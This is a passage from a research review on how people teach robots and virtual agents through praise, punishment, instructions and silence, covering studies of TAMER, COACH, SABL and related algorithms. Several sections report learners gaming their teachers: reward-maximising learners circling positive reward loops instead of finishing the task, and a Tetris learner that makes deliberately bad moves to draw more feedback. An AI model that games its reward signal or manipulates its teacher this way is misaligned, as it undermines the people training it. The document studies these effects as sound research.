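An instruction avoids this limit because it names the action. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, treat instructions as a special case of guidance that communicates exactly one action. They distinguish three ways a robot can use instructions. It can do as it is told. It can build the instruction into what it learns about the task, for example by rewarding the named action, so that picking up the bowl gets the credit that Q-learning gave to putting down the flour. Or it can learn a separate model of the teacher's instructions and use it alongside its own policy.

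Usually a programmer has to define in advance what each word or gesture means. Najar and colleagues had the robot learn these meanings while it learned the task. Suppose a teacher points left at several junctions in a maze, and turning left there turns out better than the robot predicted. The robot then strengthens its estimate that the gesture means "turn left", and it can apply that meaning wherever the teacher repeats the gesture. In simulation and on a real robot, this sped up learning and reduced the number of signals the teacher had to give. The method requires a robot that can already tell instructions from praise or blame, which Sophie's algorithm could not do.

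More recent systems accept ordinary language, which *Pack It My Way* (2026) describes as a more accessible way to give feedback, but they don't necessarily show that people prefer it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, people typed corrections until a simulated arm behaved as required, for example by keeping coffee away from electronics. The method learned the required behaviour by the end of the sequence, even from imprecise wording. But the study was designed around typed corrections, so it doesn't show what kind of feedback participants would have chosen.

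In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) let participants choose how to teach. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one learning to clean a room and the other to push a box of medication across a table, at early, middle and late stages of learning. After each video, participants wrote in their own words how they would help the robot learn. The 204 answers contained five kinds of signal: positive or negative feedback, corrective advice, demonstrations, information about the task or surroundings, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. The feedback could be about past behaviour or behaviour the person expected. One participant would give praise "when the robot orients towards the mess", before it had cleaned anything.

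Nobody in this study taught a robot, and suggesting a demonstration in a text box takes much less effort than giving one. Hilpert and colleagues deliberately avoided live teaching because they believe it leads people to distort their signals to suit the robot, which hides how they would prefer to teach. The answers are therefore useful for deciding which channels to offer, but they can't show which ones people would still be using after twenty minutes with a slow learner.

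## Feedback as a judgement of progress rather than a fixed reward

Someone who praises a robot may mean the praise as an incentive, something the robot should want more of, or as a message that it did the right thing. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. If the praise were only an incentive, he would go back to his old style once the mentor stopped reading his work, but if he took it as information about good writing, he would keep the habit. People will not go on praising a household robot for years, so it should also keep its habits after the praise stops.

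Two years later, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people mean their feedback as a reward for the learner to maximize or as information about which actions are correct. A one-step task can't distinguish the two, because a robot that maximizes praise will press a lever it was praised for pressing, and so will a robot that takes the praise to mean that pressing is correct. The two robots behave differently only when they can go back and earn the same praise again.

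### Two models of the learner

The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as ordinary reward and tries to get the highest return, as a Q-learner does. The action-signalling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind, and uses the feedback to work out which policy that is. After each signal it updates the probability of every policy the teacher might be teaching:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

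The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π*) is the learner's belief before teaching began, and each later factor is the probability that a teacher with that target would have given that signal (f₁, f₂ and so on) for that action. In every state, the learner takes the action most likely to be correct.

A robot arm that treats feedback as a signal of which action is right would not keep picking up the cup and putting it back. It uses praise for the pick-up only as evidence that picking up the cup is right, so it gains nothing by earning the same praise again.

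### Training dogs to walk home

Ho and colleagues asked people online to train virtual dogs to walk home across a three-by-three grid of garden tiles. The four-step path led up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles were out of bounds. In the first two sets of experiments, people gave feedback on a slider with a mild shock at one end and a few treats at the other. Between them were scolding, doing nothing and praise, in that order.

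A teacher who marks each step as right or wrong creates a positive reward cycle here. The dog can walk three steps along the path, two through the garden and one back to the start. The teacher praises the three steps that follow the path and the last step, which leaves the garden, and scolds the other two. Each loop earns four praises and two scoldings, so a dog that maximises reward will keep going round.

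In the first experiment, 39 people each judged single steps by 24 different dogs, which together covered every possible move. They also said what a dog would prefer, for example whether two scoldings followed by four praises were better than nothing. Taking these answers into account, Ho and colleagues found that 36 of the 39 had left at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. The average feedback was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, so praising right steps and scolding wrong ones was enough to create loops even without an overall surplus of praise.

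Another 80 people did the same task, half with only physical feedback, such as a shock or a biscuit, and half with only words. Of the 40 who gave physical feedback, 36 left a loop, as did 35 of the 40 who used words. People apparently use a biscuit the same way they use praise such as "good dog".

The evidence that feedback is not a set of incentives is stronger than the evidence that it is any particular kind of message. Only 15 of the 39 people in the first experiment were grouped as marking steps right or wrong. Another group of 16 judged the tile instead, and rewarded a dog for stepping onto the path even if it was walking away from the house. Neither model had predicted this. These teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one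 person whose feedback looked like a set of incentives.

Teachers might still stop giving such loops a positive total reward once a learner improves. The researchers had 37 people train a single dog that followed a script. It got better over five days, performed perfectly for two, and walked the six-step loop on the eighth. Of the 37 people, 24 still gave the loop more reward than punishment. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop. Their average total for it was 0.19, not reliably different from zero, although they still rewarded correct steps. The total reward for a loop can therefore shrink with time, but an average near zero probably still includes many teachers whose total was positive.

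The third set of experiments used learners that actually learned, and had three versions with 180 teachers each. One version used a dog that moved at random a fifth of the time, another used a dog that never moved at random, and the third used a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without dirtying the carpet. Each teacher taught one of six learners, four reward-maximising and two action-signalling, for ten game days.

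All six learned to stay on the path, but people had much more success in getting the action-signalling learners to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners tended to keep collecting praise on the path instead of entering the house. They could still be taught to finish, because a simulated teacher succeeded with all six by giving a high reward for entering the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards.

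People could have fixed the problem by giving smaller rewards for the steps before the last, but they did not cut these rewards any more for learners that exploited them than for learners that didn't. In the version with the randomly moving dog, the learners that could plan ahead, and so were best at exploiting rewards, even received slightly larger rewards than the learners that used trial and error.

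This seems to conflict with Knox and Stone's maze study, where teachers of far-sighted learners may have adapted by punishing more. But Knox and Stone counted all feedback, while Ho and colleagues looked at the rewards for correct steps. A teacher could keep those rewards the same and still punish more overall. Ten short game days are also weak evidence of what someone would do after a week with a physical robot.

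### The same step, three different reactions

The action-signalling learner assumes that feedback depends only on the action and the target policy, not on the learner's past behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones.

The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, alright dogs took an unnecessarily long detour round them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described in the first two runs. In the third, every dog took the long detour, so all the participants judged the same first step. They rated it from −50 to 50, and the mean rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8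 if it had been good.

A fixed feedback function such as TAMER's H(s, a) gives a step one value, so it can't account for praise in one group and punishment in the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the learner's current policy, and V(s) is the learner's average return from state s under that policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive if the action is better than the learner's usual behaviour and negative if it is worse.

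If a learner has three actions worth 1, 5 and 10 and nearly always takes the worst, V(s) is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of +4. If it nearly always takes the best, V(s) is about 10 and the middle action has an advantage of −5. The best action's advantage falls from +9 to 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why the dog trainers' rewards shrank.

The dog experiment can also test this proposal, because the advantage makes a prediction for each group:

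| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | About zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

The advantage doesn't explain the feedback from the "alright" group. Their dog did what it always did, so the advantage was about zero, but people's feedback was clearly negative. If feedback followed the advantage, people would also be harsher on a good dog's lapse than on an alright dog's habit. On average, they were less harsh, although the difference could be due to chance. The experiment does show that people respond better to a detour when it improves on what the dog did before.

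Teachers may compare the dog's behavior with what they expect it to have learned by now. Someone who has already scolded it twice for the detour may see a third detour as a failure to learn. Or people may combine a fixed penalty for any step off the best route with some credit for improvement. The data cover only one step in one task, which is not enough to separate these explanations.

### COACH and its convergence condition

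Many reinforcement learning algorithms have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates, after each action, how much better or worse things went than expected, and this estimate equals the advantage on average. If people's feedback already resembles the advantage, the teacher can take over the critic's job. That is the idea of COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Its update is

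θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The term ∇π(s, a) gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Positive feedback f moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and silence changes nothing.

Dividing by π(s, a) makes the change larger for rare actions, which compensates for their being taken less often. Suppose θ is a single number, the probability that the arm picks up the cup, and α is 0.01. If the arm picks up the cup and receives feedback of 4, θ rises by 0.01 × 4/0.2 = 0.2 if it was 0.2, but by only 0.01 × 4/0.8 = 0.05 if it was 0.8.

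COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback for an action equals Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any quantity that depends only on the state. The advantage meets this condition, with v(s) = V(s), but so do many other kinds of feedback.

This may mean that COACH can still learn despite the "alright" result. If a learner usually takes the middle of three actions, and its teacher expects it to be 3 points better by now, the teacher's feedback for the three actions would be −7, −3 and +2, where the advantages are −4, 0 and +5. The teacher would punish the learner's usual action, but on average COACH would still move towards the best one, because only the differences between actions in the same state affect the average update. A teacher who loses patience with one particular mistake and punishes it harder each time would break the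 condition. MacGlashan and colleagues measured feedback on only one action, so their experiment can't show whether people's feedback gets those differences right.

The condition also requires the teacher to know how the learner currently behaves, which people can only estimate by watching. They can do this well in a simple task. The 37 teachers of the scripted dog rated its ability after each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability.

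MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send +1, +4 or −1. COACH applied each signal to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to earlier actions. For +1 and −1, the strength fell to about 36% for actions two-thirds of a second further back. For +4, it was still about 90% for actions half a minute further back, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once.

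With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. TAMER treats feedback as a measurement of a fixed quantity, so a single reward after a burst lowered its estimate for staying still. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely, so a teacher can praise the robot less as it improves without undoing what it has learned.

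One of the researchers did all the training, using strategies that COACH was designed to support. No one has yet shown that people who have never heard of these strategies would do as well.

### Undoing an earlier lesson

In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a task where action-signalling learners are not the best choice for human teachers, contrary to what the dog experiments of 2019 suggest. Four tiles lie in a row with a door at the right-hand end. The dog starts next to the door, and the teacher has to get it to head for the door from every tile. A dog that goes straight to the door never visits the other tiles, so the teacher has to drive it away from the door first and later reverse that lesson.

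The researchers proved that a perfect teacher, who knows exactly how the learner works, could teach all the learners in their study equally fast, and estimated that this would take 11 steps on average. They therefore argue that if people do better with some learners than with others, those learners must better match what people assume about a pupil. After exclusions, 749 people remained, each of whom taught up to three dogs, with a limit of 40 steps per dog.

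| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learner, discount factor 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.1 | 47% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learner, discount factor 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 30–33% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 26–27% |

The ranges cover two groups, one of which could preview how each signal would change the dog's estimates. The preview didn't reliably raise the success rate, but successful teachers who had it needed slightly fewer steps.

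The drop at higher discount factors agrees with Knox and Stone's maze results. The low success of the action-signalling learners is harder to explain, because the version that averages feedback ignores future reward, as does the Q-learner that was easiest to train. The likely reason is that old feedback keeps too much weight. Suppose the teacher has punished the step towards the door three times with −1 and now rewards it with +1. The Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.9, so at a discount factor of 0 the estimate jumps from about −1 to 0.8. In the learner that adds up feedback, the total rises only from −3 to −2, and in the one that averages it, the average rises from −1 to −0.5. Both still rate the step as bad. They treat every signal as lasting evidence about the target behaviour, but this teacher punished a correct step on purpose because of the stage the dog had reached in its training.

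Chuang and colleagues also shuffled the order of each person's feedback on each action and used it to train 1,000 simulated Q-learners per person. None of the Q-learners learned the task, so the teachers must have changed their feedback on the same action as training went on. The task forced the teachers to do this, so the result is weaker evidence about people's habits than the reactions to the alright dog.

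All four Q-learners had the same high learning rate, so it is unclear how much of their success came from forgetting quickly. The researchers also excluded 203 of 2,247 dogs because they had learned in fewer than 11 steps, the average number the perfect teacher needs. But the perfect teacher would sometimes need fewer than its average, and excluding fast successes may have lowered the success rates of some learners more than others.

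### From description to evaluation

People using a slider can show that their judgement has changed only by how far they move it, but in conversation they can also change the kind of thing they say. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a game with ten levels. The learner had eight seconds per level to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and the teacher could send the learner any message afterwards.

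At first, teachers mostly described what was valuable ("I think Yellow is bad"). As the learners' scores improved, the teachers switched to evaluation ("Keep it up excellent"). When learners scored poorly on the sixth level, the teachers went back to describing. This reversal suggests that fatigue alone doesn't explain the earlier shift to short evaluations. But the evidence comes from one level of one game, and the program that sorted the messages sometimes made mistakes.

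The researchers then had 148 more people teach three artificial learners, and compared the results with those of the same learners working from replayed messages. Learners with a live teacher improved more over successive levels, as one would expect if teachers adjust their messages to the learner they are teaching, since a replayed message responds to a different learner's mistakes.

Two of the three learners interpreted messages using explicit rules that treated praise as absolute. "Good job" counted as evidence that the shapes the robot had just collected were valuable, even if the teacher only meant that it had done better than last time. This did little harm in this game. The best artificial learner averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score over the ten levels, and human learners averaged 44.3%, although the humans could also see their score after each level and the program could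 not.

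## How often people give feedback, when they stop, and what silence means

Teachers also change how often they give feedback, but studies disagree about the direction. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), users gave less feedback over time to Cobot, a program in the online text-chat community LambdaMOO. Cobot started conversations, commented on the mood of the room and introduced people to each other. Anyone there could reward or punish it with special commands or with ordinary ones such as "hug" and "spank", which carried less weight. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. The average reward per action fell over the five months. The amount of feedback, counting rewards and punishments alike, also fell, so users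 weren't simply becoming more critical.

In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, Thomaz and colleagues found that teachers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and that this ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. According to the MIT Media Lab, people changed how they gave rewards as they refined their mental model of the learner. This could explain the rise if they came to think that Sophie needed more feedback.

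The two results may not conflict. Someone who was satisfied with Sophie could end the session and leave, while a satisfied Cobot user stayed in the chat room and said nothing, so satisfaction lowered the amount of recorded feedback only for Cobot. Also, 218 of Cobot's 254 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, so most of them hardly taught it.

### Why people give less feedback

Isbell and colleagues think people stop giving feedback once Cobot behaves as they wish. Their best evidence comes from two of its most active teachers, users M and S. Cobot learned that M wanted "roll calls", a chat-room word game, and that S preferred remarks about the room. Both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, while Cobot was adapting to their preferences.

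Users may also have been bored or tired. Isbell and colleagues note that novelty matters a lot in LambdaMOO, where a popular new feature can become an irritant. They designed Cobot to learn fast because they expected users to lose interest quickly if training had no visible effect, but they did not test this expectation.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens if the learner starts making mistakes again:

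| Reason for giving less feedback | Response to new mistakes | What else should bring feedback back |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Little change | A rest |
| Lost interest | Little change, unless the mistakes are entertaining | Something new to watch |
| Satisfaction | More feedback at once, mostly negative | A new task |
| Belief that feedback has no effect | Little change, even if the teacher notices the mistakes | A visible response to a signal |

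A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage would look like a satisfied teacher here, because both would resume giving feedback when the learner lapses. A teacher may also be tired, bored and satisfied at once. Still, a learner can make mistakes on purpose to test whether a quiet teacher is still willing to teach.

### Mistakes that draw more feedback

Before building such a learner, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether it matters that people know they are teaching. University students watched a TAMER learner place pieces in Tetris and pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The researchers told 27 students that the learner was learning from their feedback and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although the learner was learning from both groups.

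Over 720 moves, people who knew they were teaching did not differ significantly from people who didn't know, either in how often they gave feedback or in how well their learners performed. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. This suggests that designers gain nothing by deceiving teachers. However, some of the researchers had expected people who knew they were teaching to cut back sharply on feedback once the learner seemed good enough, while others had expected them to pay more attention and give more feedback. Both effects could be real and have cancelled out.

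In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to press a key whenever the learner made a good or bad move. In the second, they asked people to press a key "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the learner. People gave less feedback in the second experiment, although the learner was almost identical. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, but the result suggests that some differences in feedback frequency between studies come from the wording of the instructions.

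The second experiment had three groups. For 19 people, the learner always made the move with the highest predicted feedback. For 30 others, it made worse moves when they gave less feedback. After each move it updated two numbers and divided one by the other:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the teacher gave feedback, or 0.2a if not

b ← 0.2b + 1

frequency = a / b

The learner reacted almost immediately to changes in how often people gave feedback, because the factor of 0.2 gives old feedback very little weight. After a long run of feedback on every move, the frequency is 1. One silent move lowers it to 0.2, and a second lowers it to 0.04. The learner then chose among its best, second-best and three lower-ranked moves, and the worse moves generally became more likely as the frequency fell.

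The last 30 people were each paired with a teacher from the second group, and their learner misbehaved according to how often that teacher gave feedback. This pairing separates the effect of seeing bad moves from the effect of seeing them in response to one's own silence.

Across all 79 people, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups, but the learners' performance did. When Knox and colleagues tested the learners without any deliberate mistakes, those that had always made their best move did better than those that had misbehaved in response to their own teacher (p = 0.015) or another learner's teacher (p = 0.024).

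The finding that misbehaviour draws more feedback comes from a subset of the teachers. Many learners never got good at Tetris, and a deliberately bad move doesn't stand out if the normal ones are bad too. So the researchers kept only teachers whose learners regularly cleared more than ten lines per game, and dropped anyone paired with an excluded teacher. Among the remaining 36, people whose silence made the learner misbehave gave more feedback than those with the well-behaved learner, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

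This selection alone could have produced the difference. It kept 16 of the 19 people with a well-behaved learner, but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups. Successful teachers also gave more feedback in general, so if a misbehaving learner is harder to train, the people who succeed with it may be those who would have given a lot of feedback anyway.

Deliberate mistakes therefore seem unwise, because the loss in performance is clearer than the gain in feedback. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves may teach the learner to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to tell good moves from the best. They also suggest that the teachers may have become frustrated and judged less well. Knox and colleagues propose relabelling the same moves with a fixed feedback rule to test whether the choice of moves alone was enough to cause the loss, but they had not done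 this.

### Showing teachers a score, or letting them give instructions

A learner can also try to keep its teacher interested without playing badly. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) added a bar graph above the Tetris board in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*. The graph showed 16 people how many lines the learner had cleared in each game, and showed 19 others how uncertain the learner was about its moves. A control group of 16 had no graph. Everyone could train the learner online as often as they liked for up to a week.

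| Compared with the control group | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | +220% | +128% |
| Moves during training | +565% | +274% |
| Key presses for feedback | +165% | +390% |
| Lines cleared per game after training (control: 926.5) | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both graphs significantly increased the number of key presses. The performance group had 6.65 times as many moves as the control group but only 2.65 times as many key presses, so it gave about 60% less feedback per move. The uncertainty group gave about 31% more per move than the control group. These are ratios of group averages, which a few very long sessions could distort. The performance graph seems to have increased total feedback by making people stay longer.

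The differences in lines cleared could be due to chance (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and 0.24 for the uncertainty graph), although the abstract reports that performance increased with the performance graph. Nearly five times as many key presses probably did not produce an obviously better learner.

Li and colleagues explain this with the saying "you get what you measure". Their uncertainty score was a weighted distance to the three most similar situations in which the learner had already received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. If all three are at a distance of 10, the score is 10. One key press adds the current situation at a distance of 0, which lowers the score to 4.5 even if the teacher pressed the wrong key. So a teacher could shrink the bars without teaching anything useful. People in this group did spread their feedback over a wider range of situations, including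 stacks piled high in the middle, where Li and colleagues doubt it helped.

People may also take part more if they can tell the learner what to do. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, ten students judged the last action of a Mountain Car learner, and ten others told it whether to go left or right next. They could stop when they thought it had learned or when they got tired. The group giving instructions advised the learner on more than twice as many steps as the other group (p = 0.037). But the researchers consider the share of steps with advice a better measure, because runs vary in length. That share was nearly twice as high for instructions, with a p-value of about 0.11. The researchers counted this as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146. That is exactly the p-value of another of their results, that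 the instruction group rated the learner higher for following advice.

If the difference is real, the belief that feedback has no effect could explain it. The learner always followed an instruction at once, but a judgement might have no visible effect. Most people in both groups said they were happy with how much time they had spent.

### How a Bayesian learner reads silence

TAMER ignores a teacher's silence, and a Q-learner treats it as a reward of 0. But silence can mean mild approval from a teacher who only points out mistakes, or mild disapproval from one who only praises.

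Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, looked at how people taught a virtual dog to chase rats out of a corn field. They sorted teachers by whether they responded to more than half of the dog's right actions and more than half of its wrong ones:

| Strategy | Usually responds to | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Right and wrong actions | 93 |
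| Reward-focused | Right actions only | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Wrong actions only | 6 |
| Inactive | Neither | 3 |

The numbers add up to 227, more than the 169 people in the two studies, so some people were probably counted more than once. Even so, in the most common strategy, silence usually meant that the dog had gone the wrong way.

Loftin and colleagues built an algorithm, SABL ("Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning"), that takes this into account. It assumes that the teacher misjudges an action with probability ε. A teacher who thinks the action was right stays silent with probability μ₊, and one who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is then

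P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a rat appears and the dog has no idea whether to run up, down, left or right, so each has a 25% chance of being correct. It runs left and the teacher says nothing. With ε = 0.05 and a reward-focused teacher (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), silence has a probability of 0.14 if left was right and 0.86 if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that left is right falls to

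0.25 × 0.14 / (0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.86) ≈ 5%

With a punishment-focused teacher (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), the two probabilities of silence swap, and silence raises the chance to 67%. With a balanced teacher (both 0.1), silence leaves it at 25%. Explicit praise raises it to 86% whatever the teacher's strategy, because the strategy affects only how silence is interpreted.

SABL must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, but a second version, I-SABL, infers it. Suppose the dog already knows where to run for one rat, but runs the wrong way and gets no feedback. If I-SABL initially treated the three strategies above as equally likely, it now assigns a 78% probability to the reward-focused one. When another rat appears somewhere new and the dog's first guess also gets no feedback, the estimated probability that the guess was right falls from 25% to about 10%.

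In the first user study, dogs trained with SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Dogs that treated feedback as a number did so in 17% of sessions if they ignored silence and 19% if they counted it as 0. These learners also added up repeated key presses, while SABL used only the last one, so the gap isn't due only to how they handled silence. The second study better tests whether inferring the trainer's strategy helps. Amateur dog trainers were the teachers, and I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL.

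In simulations, wrong assumptions about the teacher's strategy slowed learning or often made it fail. With a reward-focused teacher, I-SABL needed an average of 69 steps to identify the intended behaviour in a grid world. SABL needed 65 steps if it assumed the correct strategy and 153 if it assumed a balanced one. If it assumed a punishment-focused teacher, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after mistakes as approval. If a learner cannot tell which strategy its teacher uses, ignoring silence is better than acting on a wrong guess.

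SABL and I-SABL both assume that a teacher keeps the same strategy throughout, but Cobot's users gave less feedback of either kind once it had learned what they liked. In the rat example, after a reward-focused teacher praises the dog twice for going left, the probability that left is the correct direction is about 99%. If the teacher then stops responding because they are satisfied, four silences lower it to 8%, and SABL switches to another direction. I-SABL could revise its guess about the teacher's strategy, but it cannot represent a teacher who used to praise and has stopped because the dog is doing well.

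### Telling people what their silence will mean

A designer could tell teachers how the learner will interpret silence instead of inferring what they mean by it. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one key for correct moves and another for bad ones. They first judged two videos with no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged mirror images of the same two videos, flipped so that they looked new.

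On average, people were silent 30% of the time. The researchers used each set of judgements to influence the choices of a Q-learner, much as Advise does, and measured its average score over 1,000 games:

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People without instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
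| People instructed that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People instructed that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the program, probably because they accepted several ways of winning, while the program criticised every move that differed from its own. Telling people that silence means approval made their feedback less useful. The same instruction told them to press the "correct" key only when they were sure a move was the best one, so they may have left many decent moves unmarked. Both instructed groups were judging the videos for the second time, so fatigue or practice can't easily explain why only one group got worse.

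Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as approval worked best, even when the teachers had been told that silence meant disapproval. This need not contradict Loftin and colleagues, because treating silence as approval would have helped whatever the teachers meant by it. The videos showed games the experimenters had played, with far better moves than a random player would make, and a learner that took every move in them as good did better than one that took every move as bad.

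Loftin and colleagues' model shows how both results can hold. If 90% of the moves in a video are right, silence from a reward-focused teacher lowers the chance that a particular move is right from 90% to 59%. The silence is evidence against the move, but the move is still more likely to be right than one chosen at random.

### When a supervisor doesn't step in

Silence may be more informative if the teacher can take control. In *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), an expert watches a robot car drive, takes over when it is about to leave the track, steers it back and returns control. The paper's algorithm, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that whatever the car does while the expert leaves it alone is good enough. A takeover shows that the situation just before it was bad, and the expert's steering demonstrates how to recover.

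The algorithm turns each of these observations into a constraint on the car's value estimates. The estimates must fall on the acceptable side of a threshold for situations where the expert didn't take over, and on the other side for situations that prompted a takeover. The car can therefore learn to stay near the middle of the track even if the expert never demonstrates driving there. In tests with a simulated and a real car, the algorithm learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control (a few hundred samples).

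"Good enough" is a weaker judgement than "correct", and it provides no signal for improving the car's driving once the expert stops intervening. But it probably fits a supervisor's silence better than that of someone watching a virtual dog, because a supervisor who ignores a mistake may have to deal with a crashed car, while a teacher can safely ignore a dog that runs the wrong way.

The assumption that silence means approval fails when the supervisor isn't paying attention. Spencer and colleagues say that letting the expert decide when to take over reduces the burden of staying alert but doesn't eliminate it. If a tired supervisor misses a car drifting towards the edge of the road, the algorithm records the drift as good enough.

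## Mistakes, inconsistency and changing standards in feedback

A supervisor who misses a drifting car has made a mistake, and many researchers would call it noise. They use the same word for several other things that have little in common. Suppose a household robot puts a knife in the dishwasher, where it will rust, and its teacher presses the key for praise. The teacher could have meant to press the other key. Teachers could also disagree, if the person giving feedback doesn't care about the knife and someone else in the house does. The teacher could be inconsistent, having scolded the robot for this on Monday and praised it on Tuesday for no particular reason. Or the teacher's standard may be changing. If the robot dropped every knife on the floor last week, the teacher may be pleased that it got this one into the dishwasher at all, and will expect more once it does so every time.

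Collecting more feedback helps with slips and random inconsistency, because the correct signals eventually outnumber the wrong ones. It doesn't settle a disagreement. If members of a household want different things, more signals only give a more precise estimate of how divided they are. Signals given before a teacher's standard changed were right at the time, but a learner that keeps them all averages the teacher's old preferences with the current ones.

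A teacher who doesn't know that the knife rusts poses a different problem. He mistakenly praises the robot every time, and this consistency makes him look like the most reliable teacher in the household.

### How often people are wrong

In papers on these algorithms, researchers often assume teachers' error rates instead of measuring them. Cederborg and colleagues assumed that their 26 Pac-Man teachers were right 70% of the time. In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) reviewed 18 papers on robot learning from feedback and found that 13 used simulated teachers, most of which answered immediately and never made a mistake. One paper added a second simulated teacher that was wrong 32.7% of the time to represent a non-expert.

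To measure a teacher's error rate, a researcher has to know the right answer. Huang and colleagues take the right answer from a fully trained model and define accuracy as the share of the robot's actions that received correct feedback. Actions that get no feedback lower the score, so a teacher who is always right but responds to only 60% of actions has an accuracy of 0.6. Praise for anything but the best action counts as an error, even if the teacher is praising an improvement. Judging people against a model or program can also penalise good judgement. Judged against Cederborg and colleagues' program, for example, people were wrong when they accepted a way of winning that differed from the program's.

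Accuracy is one of five dimensions in Huang and colleagues' model of how teachers vary, along with frequency, delay, bias towards praise or punishment, and strictness. The model is meant to make simulated teachers more like people. In a proof-of-concept study, the researchers obtained its values both from participants' actual feedback and by asking participants to adjust the simulated teacher until it behaved as they would. The strictness measure is flawed because it can give a strict teacher and a lenient one the same score. It averages the mean rank of the praised actions, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, with one minus the mean rank of the criticised ones. With four equally common actions, a teacher who praises only the best and criticises the rest scores 5/6, and so does a far more lenient teacher who criticises only the worst and praises the rest.

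Disagreement between teachers is easier to count than mistakes, because counting it doesn't require a right answer. In Ho and colleagues' first dog experiment, 15 people marked steps as right or wrong, while 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto. The two groups disagree when a dog walks backwards along the path. If everyone judged as their group label suggests, two of these 31 people picked at random would disagree about such a step roughly half the time, without either making a mistake.

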